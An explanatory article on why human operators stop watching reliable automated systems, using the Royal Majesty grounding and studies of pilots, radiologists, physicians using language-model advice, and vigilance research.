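# Why people stop watching automated systems until they fail, and how to keep them alert

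## What does it mean to watch over an automated system?

Supervising automation means overseeing a machine that does a task by itself and stepping in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise chemical plants and power stations, and programmers now supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out tasks with many steps. The operator is the person responsible for noticing that the machine has gone wrong, whatever their job title. Most of these machines work correctly nearly all the time, and operators tend to check them less the longer they run without failing. Operators still notice a failure that sets off an alarm, but one with no obvious sign can go on for many hours, as happened aboard a cruise ship in 1995.

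### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The voyage to Boston, 677 nautical miles, normally took about 41 hours. An autopilot steered the ship along a track the crew had programmed, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the cable from the GPS antenna had come apart at its connector within 52 minutes of departure. The investigators never established why. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have tripped over it, and it had been painted over at least twice.

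Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate ignored the sideways push of wind and current. The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps, much like a wristwatch's, and with the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

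The autopilot kept steering by these positions as though they came from satellites. Its maker, STN Atlas, had assumed that a failed GPS receiver would send blank or frozen position data. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to send dead-reckoned positions with a flag marking them invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had parted, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings. They agreed almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound as the ship's true error grew to 17 nautical miles, or about 31 kilometres.

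The officers had several ways to discover that the ship was off its track. It carried a second position receiver, Loran-C, which uses signals from radio stations on land, and after the grounding this receiver showed the ship's correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That seems inconsistent with how far off its track the ship already was, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when less than 3 metres of water lay under the keel, but it was set to 0, the setting for harbour. At 3 metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

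The officers could also have checked the ship's position by looking out from the bridge. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo when and where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he thought a visual check unnecessary because the displays showed the ship on course. The second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, never found the next buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then some high red lights (on radio towers on Nantucket Island), and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt,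 but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly, defects in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. It thought the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it. The case is therefore poor evidence for blaming inattention alone, though it illustrates how much an experienced crew can overlook when every screen shows consistent information.

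### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers have two names for what the NTSB called overreliance, and the two overlap.

The older one is complacency, which authors have defined in different ways. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew three features from the competing definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance suffers as a result.

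The second feature is the awkward one, because someone has to supply the standard. Majesty Cruise Line required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how. The master asked for a position on the paper chart every hour, and the officers plotted one by copying the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The electronic map used the same source, so the chart had to agree with it, and plotting twice as often would have revealed nothing. A useful standard has to count only checks that could expose the fault, and it has to bear some relation to the risk. Complacency, then, is checking an automated system less than its real chance of failure warrants, so that the operator misses failures or finds them late. It is disputed whether operators who rarely check a very reliable machine are making a mistake at all.

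The third feature makes complacency depend partly on luck. The second officer testified that it was not his practice to check the GPS against Loran-C. On a voyage with an intact cable, skipping that check would have done no harm, so it would not have been complacency under the three-part definition.

Automation bias is the use of a machine's advice, or its silence, in place of one's own search for evidence. It concerns how an operator reaches a decision, whereas complacency concerns how much the operator checks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. The Royal Majesty's officers made this error for a day and a half, when nobody looked for a fault in the GPS because no alarm sounded. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong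 advice or false alarm. The chief officer's mistake comes close to this, since he accepted the wrong buoy partly because he relied on a wrong position. In a clearer example, an automated checklist in a flight simulator wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and most of them did so although other cockpit instruments contradicted it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount that simulator study and also distinguish operators who never consult the contrary evidence from operators who know of it and follow the machine anyway. They call the first weak automation bias and the second strong, and they regard the weak form as much the same as complacency. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer, who did not confirm his buoy by eye, roughly fits the weak form. The second officer, who followed the map despite a missing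 buoy and several lookouts' reports, roughly fits the strong one. More checking would have helped the chief officer, but it is less clear that it would have helped the second officer, who already had the evidence and gave it no weight.

### Watching a machine and waiting for its alarm

An operator can oversee a machine by watching it directly or by relying on an automated monitor, a system that checks the machine and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. People often call both "monitoring", but they are different jobs and go wrong in different ways.

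Direct watching on the Royal Majesty would have meant reading the whole GPS screen, including the small letters, and comparing the coordinates with Loran-C. Direct watching depends on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, and it fails when attention lapses. Relying on the position alarm required much less effort from the officers, who had only to respond when it sounded and otherwise assume that all was well. This arrangement can fail even when the operator is alert, because an alarm is silent both when there is no fault and when there is a fault it cannot detect, and the operator cannot tell from the console which is the case. The NTSB called what happened after the cable separated a "silent" failure, a useful term for any failure that produces no alarm, error message or other obvious sign. A visible failure is one that does produce such a sign.

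The officers had good reason to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. In earlier months the signal had sometimes degraded for a few minutes, and the radar map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually gone off. The letters "SOL" and "DR" had also appeared, and the NTSB suggested that the officers may have learned to pay them little attention. It called the result primary/backup inversion, a term from aviation research. The status letters were the primary sign of trouble and the alarm was a backup, but the crew relied on the alarm alone.

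An automated monitor can improve people's overall performance while making them worse at catching the events it misses. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flight task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response, and half had only the instruments. The students with the monitor knew that it could miss things and that the instruments were always right. The monitor gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, but they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall.

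A working alarm can also go silent before anyone has dealt with the problem. In the Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025), a ship's GPS receiver lost its signal around a change of watch, and the electronic chart and one radar carried on by dead reckoning. Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems over ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them, the alarms stopped, and nobody did anything more. The officer going off watch had seen the problem before and assumed that his relief knew about it.

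### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Twelve years before the Royal Majesty ran aground, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why jobs like these tend to go badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, where automatic controllers run the process and a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what people might expect.

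She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible and leave them the tasks he cannot think how to automate. Nobody chose these remaining tasks because people do them well. The operators have to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skill, and automation has removed the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people readily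 recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, but someone who has to take over in a hurry has no time for that. A plant that needs a human takeover probably has something wrong with it, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

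Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, above all Norman Mackworth's from 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". That is too strong, because studies usually find a vigilance decrement, in which detection falls or response time rises as the watch goes on, and an operator whose detection has fallen still catches some faults. Her practical conclusion still holds that a plant that must not miss a rare fault needs an automatic alarm. She then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working, since the operator will not if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing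 what they are, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did every hour.

STN Atlas had recognized part of the difficulty. In its manual for the ship's autopilot, the company warned that situations could arise where "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system". It proposed automating the supervision as well, which raises Bainbridge's question about the alarm again.

Her last step does not depend on boredom. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the controller weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen. He can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and to do that he needs to know what correct behaviour looks like.

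*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, and some of its claims could be right even if others are wrong. The Royal Majesty case supports its claim about watching far better than its claim about lost skill. The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer had served on four passenger ships built in the 1950s. These men knew how to identify a buoy and read a Loran-C receiver, but some of them lacked experience of the automation going wrong. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks of on-the-job training, from manuals and colleagues, and the NTSB thought he had probably seen very few malfunctions in that time.

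## How often do people miss an automated system's failure?

Experimenters have tested Bainbridge's claim about watching for unlikely faults by measuring the catch rate, the share of failures that the operator detects. It has ranged from nearly all failures to about one in five, and it depends heavily on how much other work the operator has to do.

### One task or several

An early test found no clear sign that people had come to depend on an automated aid. In *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), people's only task was to look for aircraft on conflicting courses on a simulated radar screen. Some had an automated aid that pointed out the conflicts, but it failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. At those two moments, their performance did not differ reliably from that of people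 working without the aid.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, participants had three tasks at once. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel supply by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. Their third task was to notice and deal with any malfunction the routine missed.

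For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions caught. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether or not the reliability varied.

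Some people in the constant-reliability condition had the poor routine throughout. It missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, so frequent failure does not seem to be enough to keep people checking. A change in the failure rate may work better, since frequent failures stand out more after ten minutes with few. This would be hard to use as a remedy, because a designer could copy the varying condition only by making a reliable system less reliable from time to time.

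The 33% should be compared with a baseline, since people also miss malfunctions without automation. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, describes a comparison that Parasuraman and other colleagues summarized in 1996. People who did the tracking and fuel tasks while watching the engine gauges unaided detected 70% of the malfunctions. With the gauges automated, they detected less than 40%. On those figures, automation lowered detection by about 30 percentage points, a large loss but much smaller than the 67-point gap between 33% and perfect detection.

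Older studies disagree about whether people notice failures better when they are steering by hand. In 1977 Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulator with no visibility, flying by hand, with full automation, or with automation of only the lateral or the longitudinal axis. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. But in experiments from 1978 onwards with a simpler tracking task, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people detected failures faster and more accurately when they were steering. Rouse suggested in 1981, and Gawron finds it plausible, that steering helps if it gives the operator direct clues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. This agrees with the 1993 result. Handing a task to a machine does not in itself make people miss the machine's failures, but they are likely to miss them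 when other tasks compete for their attention.

### When the machine fails only once

Laboratory automation fails far more often than an airline would accept from an autopilot. Even the better routine in the 1993 study missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. Real operators might behave quite differently with a more reliable machine.

Earlier experiments had high failure rates, so several researchers tested automation that failed only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, found that people were less likely to notice the failure when they had several tasks rather than one, and when it came late in a session rather than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that as a system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it worse. The earlier experiments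 therefore probably overestimated how well people monitor reliable equipment.

In *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulated car that steered itself and kept its distance from other traffic. When the automation failed to respond to an emergency ahead, only about half of the drivers took back control. A collision is about as strong a reason to intervene as a laboratory can simulate, so low stakes alone are unlikely to explain the misses in the other experiments.

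Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues ran the closest test of a nearly perfect machine in *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021). They had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, failing to report one target (a miss) and reporting one that was not there (a false alarm). Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. With a sample of this size, the 34% could easily be ten points higher or lower, but most people would still have overlooked the miss.

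A false alarm prompts the operator to check something, but a miss gives no prompt, so only an operator who is already looking can notice it. That probably explains much of the gap between the two figures, though each comes from a single event. Participants who detected the errors came to trust the system less, while those who did not came to trust it more, because the undetected failures looked to them like further evidence that the system worked.

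Pilots show a similar difference between failures that are easy and hard to see. Gawron recounts a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot failed during the final approach. Sometimes it went dead, and sometimes it slowly pushed the aircraft off course. The pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which it went dead (18%), but only 5 of the 216 in which it pushed the aircraft off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot, about twice as long as to notice a push. These catch rates are far higher than 34%, but a final approach is short and pilots have good reason to watch their instruments closely during it.

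### Experienced pilots and radiologists

Most participants in the laboratory experiments had little training and nothing at stake. Professionals do somewhat better in some studies. In the 1996 summary that Gawron describes, pilots detected a larger share of the automation's failures than other participants, but still less than 60%.

Professionals also act on false warnings. In *Automation Bias*, a separate study from the one with the faulty checklist, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. At one point an electronic message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot who encountered this event shut the engine down, although the pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough by itself to establish a fire. Afterwards, about two thirds remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that the simulator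 had never displayed.

A pilot might reasonably defend the decision, because ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine, but this doesn't explain the false memories. These pilots seem to have believed that they had checked the warning, so asking operators whether they verify warnings is a poor way to find out.

In breast screening, the serious error is to overlook something. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, studied specialists who read mammograms with a program that marks suspicious areas. Readers detected 46% of the cancers the program had left unmarked when they worked without it, but only 21% when they used it. With the program, they made omission errors because they took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

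A newer kind of aid had the same effect more than twenty years later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026) in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. With the prompts, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the AI missed. In both studies, the aid cut detection of the cancers it missed by roughly half. The sample in the newer study was very small, and the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

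Long experience seems to protect people only partly. Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

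Experts did better in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features. When the system marked such a feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as completely normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. Readers may also find it easier to dismiss a mark they can inspect than to resist a suggested rating. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The later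 studies are consistent with that, though they suggest that experience makes some difference.

### Faulty advice from large language models

A mammography aid marks places on an image, while a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can propose a diagnosis and give fluent reasons for it. Checking the model's advice may therefore require the physician to work through the whole case again.

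*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The physicians didn't have to use the recommendations and could also consult conventional reference sources. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

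Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages probably understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, its leading diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with flawed ones. This rough inference suggests that wrong advice raised the error rate from about one case in ten to nearly four in ten.

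However, both groups had an AI system to consult, so the trial shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not how they would have done without any. The mammography studies by Alberdi and Taib included unaided reading, so they are better evidence that an aid can make people do worse than they would alone. The trial also had no untrained physicians, as Sánchez points out. It therefore can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the problem, only that the training didn't prevent it.

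The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured performance both before and after advice. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so the advice helped on average.

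The important cases for oversight are the 48 in which the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 64.6%. They gave up a correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, and in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged a source more generously. Even so, the physicians were following the common advice to look at the evidence before accepting the machine's answer, and in these cases the evidence misled them.

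Physicians were more resistant to wrong AI advice in another large study, an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) with nearly 800 people and an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while the accuracy of experienced primary care physicians held steady. But physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Chanda's physicians always answered first, so their 64.6% may be higher than it would be in a clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen.

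Published rates can differ because researchers divide by different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the results above, because the 560 include all the assessments made with AI support, many of which involved no wrong advice. In Chanda's study, physicians who had been right gave in to wrong advice about a third of the time, but dividing the 23 correct answers they abandoned by all 736 decisions gives only 3%. A rate based on all decisions estimates how much harm an aid does overall, but judging whether a physician is a dependable check on the aid requires the rate for cases where the physician was right and the advice was wrong.

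People also reject correct advice from automated systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the American public followed wrong advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The experiment could not detect omission errors because the aid always gave advice, and it has little bearing on what happens when a machine has worked for months and then fails to warn of a problem.

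### Failures that come once in months

Foroughi's participants watched for 40 minutes, while a full-time operator whose machine fails twice a year works about a thousand hours between failures. Catch rates fall as reliability rises and as a session goes on, but no experiment described here supports extending either trend until the catch rate is close to zero. The rate might level off after the first hour, or keep falling for weeks as the operator's habits change.

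Some other differences between the laboratory and the workplace make people miss fewer failures in experiments than they would at work, and others make them miss more. Participants expect something to happen, which should make them more watchful than someone on an ordinary night shift. But most have only just learned the task, and they have no colleagues to notice what they miss. They also usually have only seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a ship's officer who overlooks a fault at noon may still find it at four. The experiments therefore measure whether people notice a failure promptly, but in some jobs it matters more whether anyone notices before harm is done.

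Sánchez argues that the mammography experiments with many planted errors show that readers are susceptible to wrong or missing prompts, but not how large the effect is in practice. That seems right, though the effect in practice is not necessarily smaller. A reader has much less reason to doubt an aid that has been right all month than one that has just made several mistakes.

Large trials in ordinary practice measure how well people and automated systems perform together, not how often people miss the system's failures. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI. The AI's help made up for any cancers that readers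 overlooked because the AI had not marked them. But the trial did not report how often readers caught the cancers that the AI missed, so that rate could be low despite the good overall result.

Directly measuring how often people miss rare failures would take a long time. If each operator's machine failed twice a year, researchers would have to follow 50 operators for a year to observe 100 failures, and they would need an independent way to find the ones the operators missed. Accident reports cannot provide the rate either, because they describe failures that ended badly and rarely include those that someone caught in time or that did no harm. The NTSB learned about the Royal Majesty's broken antenna connection because the ship ran aground. If the signal had come back while the ship was in open water, the failure would probably have left no public record.

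## Why does attention leave a system that works?

An operator may miss a failure because they were looking somewhere else, looked straight at the fault without taking it in, or were half asleep at the end of a long watch. Researchers have proposed causes for each of these lapses, and the evidence for some causes is much stronger than for others.

### Attention moves to the tasks that need it

Someone with six displays can look at only one of them at a time. The SEEV model (for salience, effort, expectancy and value) predicts which one it will be. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into a NASA program that simulates pilots at work. For each area a pilot could look at, the program calculates

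P = (s × S) − (ef × EF) + (ex × EX) + (v × V)

The capital letters stand for properties of the display and the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the person. It is easier to treat P as a score for comparing areas than as the probability it is meant to be, because the sum can fall below zero.

Salience (S) is how strongly an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues rate it from 1, for a change with no increase in brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head. The program calculates it as the angle to the new area divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something new in an area. In turbulence, a pilot looks often at the attitude indicator because its horizon line keeps moving. During a steady descent, the altimeter changes at a constant rate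 that the pilot can predict, so its expectancy is zero.

Value (V) depends on how much the display matters to the current tasks. In one example, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.5. The main flight display helps only with speed and heading, and has a value of 0.08.

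The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty would have had a very low score. Suppose all four weights are 1, an arbitrary choice. After the chirps stopped, nothing on the receiver drew attention, so its salience was 0. It was in the chart room behind the officer's seat, so the effort was 1. The officers did not expect its status to change, so expectancy was 0. Even with the maximum value of 1, the total is 0. The electronic map was in front of the officer, so the effort was 0, and it changed a little as the ship moved, so expectancy was 0.33. With the same salience and value as the receiver, the map scores 1.33. On this model, most people in that seat would have watched the map and ignored the receiver.

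The model fits pilots' eye movements well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. Predicting whether pilots will notice unexpected events is harder. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something abnormal happened, such as another vehicle moving onto the runway. They compared the pilots' miss rates with the predictions of a version of SEEV that covers noticing as well as looking. The correlation was 0.73, so the model accounted for about half of the variation in miss rates.

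Those 25 studies only partly support the idea that expectancy matters. When the abnormal event was outside the window, pilots missed 50% of first surprises but only 23% of later ones. When it was on the cockpit instruments, they missed 41% of both first and later surprises. The 50% may also be too high, because many of the studies behind it gave pilots an extra display that drew their eyes down into the cockpit.

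Air traffic controllers also look less at what a machine is checking for them. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected aircraft on conflicting courses. While the aid was accurate, the controllers performed better and found the work easier. They also looked at the radar less when the aid was running, and when it was inaccurate they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Shifting their attention away from the radar was sensible while the aid worked, but it left them less prepared for the aid's errors.

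This account fits the 1993 flight-simulation experiment, in which people monitored well when they had no other task. It does not explain why participants with the less reliable routine monitored badly, since frequent failures should have led them to expect more and keep watching.

### Looking without seeing

People can miss failures even when the automated display is where they are already looking. In 1997, Duley and colleagues used the same kind of flight task but superimposed the engine gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone who was steering had the gauges in view the whole time. People still monitored the automation poorly, so moving the display into the operator's line of sight may not be enough to solve the problem.

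Dietrich Manzey's research group in Germany found something similar in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the operator could check each diagnosis by opening the system's readings. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some of the people who accepted it had opened all the readings needed to tell that it was wrong. The record of which readings they opened can't establish why they accepted it. They may have glanced at the numbers without comparing them with the diagnosis, much as the Royal Majesty's officers copied coordinates onto a chart, or they may have noticed the contradiction and assumed that the aid was right.

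Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tested it on 60 people who were not pilots in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*. For the last five minutes of a simulated landing, 20 people flew by hand, 20 steered while automation controlled the speed, and 20 watched automation do everything. About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove onto the runway ahead.

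Afterwards, 17 of the 20 people with full automation said they had not seen the truck, compared with 15 of those flying by hand and 10 of those with partial automation. People with almost nothing to do did about as badly as people who were fully occupied. The researchers had told participants to report any deviation in flight path or speed but had not mentioned vehicles on the runway, so they may have had spare attention but no reason to direct it there. The study relied on a questionnaire and did not track eye movements, so some participants may never have looked at the truck. Pilots might do better because they learn to check that a runway is clear.

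Some of these misses may be close to random. *Errors in visual search* reports that people in laboratory searches seem to miss clearly visible targets almost by chance, so someone who overlooks a target once may well see it the next time. Such errors are hard to reduce except by spending more time and attention on the search. A second look would therefore help an operator whose attention lapsed briefly, but it would do little for one who had read the contrary evidence and dismissed it.

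### Trust

Researchers usually find only a weak link between how much people say they trust an automated system and how well they monitor it, even though trust seems like the obvious reason operators stop checking a machine.

This is partly a problem of measurement. An experiment with one or two failures measures each person's monitoring very crudely, because chance partly determines whether someone is looking when a failure occurs. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose the true correlation between trust and poor monitoring is 0.5, a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and catching a single failure has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.25. With 73 participants, the number in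 Foroughi's experiment, a correlation that size would be statistically significant little more than half the time.

Trust is also only one influence on where people look. A busy operator may distrust a machine but have no time to check it, and an operator with a single task may trust the machine completely but watch it because they have nothing else to do. Trust is unlikely to explain the effect of extra tasks in the 1993 experiment, because people with three tasks had no obvious reason to trust the automated routine more than people with one did.

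Even where trust and poor monitoring occur together, trust may not be the cause. In Bailey and Scerbo's study, for example, higher reliability could have separately increased trust and worsened monitoring. In Foroughi's experiment, participants' trust changed depending on whether they had caught the errors, so a trust rating taken at the end of such a session would partly reflect how well the person had monitored.

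What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. Airline pilots studied by Mosier and Skitka, for example, acted on a kind of fire message that they had said would not be enough by itself. Reminding operators not to trust a machine too much is therefore unlikely to change how they monitor it unless something else about the job changes.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators tended to miss signals near the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a test published in 1948. People watched a blank clock face for two hours while a hand moved around it in small, equal steps, and they had to report the occasional larger jump. Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and more gradually after that.

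When people report fewer signals as a task goes on, they may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such tasks, distinguishes between sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from background) and the criterion (the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a signal). A person with a stricter criterion reports fewer real signals and also raises fewer false alarms. In most vigilance experiments, correct reports and false alarms fall together and sensitivity hardly changes. Sensitivity does fall in some demanding tasks, chiefly those that present at least 24 events a minute and require the person to compare each one with something held in memory.

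Researchers disagree about why attention declines. Some think that watching exhausts it. Levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline rise in people on watch, as they do during hard mental work, which would be surprising if the watchers were simply idle. An older explanation is that people get bored because too little happens to keep them alert. In a clock test in 1965, Jane Mackworth gave amphetamine to half of the 56 people, and it greatly reduced the decline without improving their sensitivity. That fits the boredom explanation, though a stimulant might also help a tired person keep up an effort. The idea that the brain stops responding to repeated events has less support, because recordings show that its early response to each event can stay just as strong while detection falls.

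A third possibility is that people start thinking about something else. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) had six volunteers steer a simulated drone around obstacles for 45 minutes and, on another day, watch an automated system do it. The volunteers had to acknowledge each automated manoeuvre, so they pressed buttons about as often as when they were steering. About every two minutes, they filled in a questionnaire on what they had been attending to.

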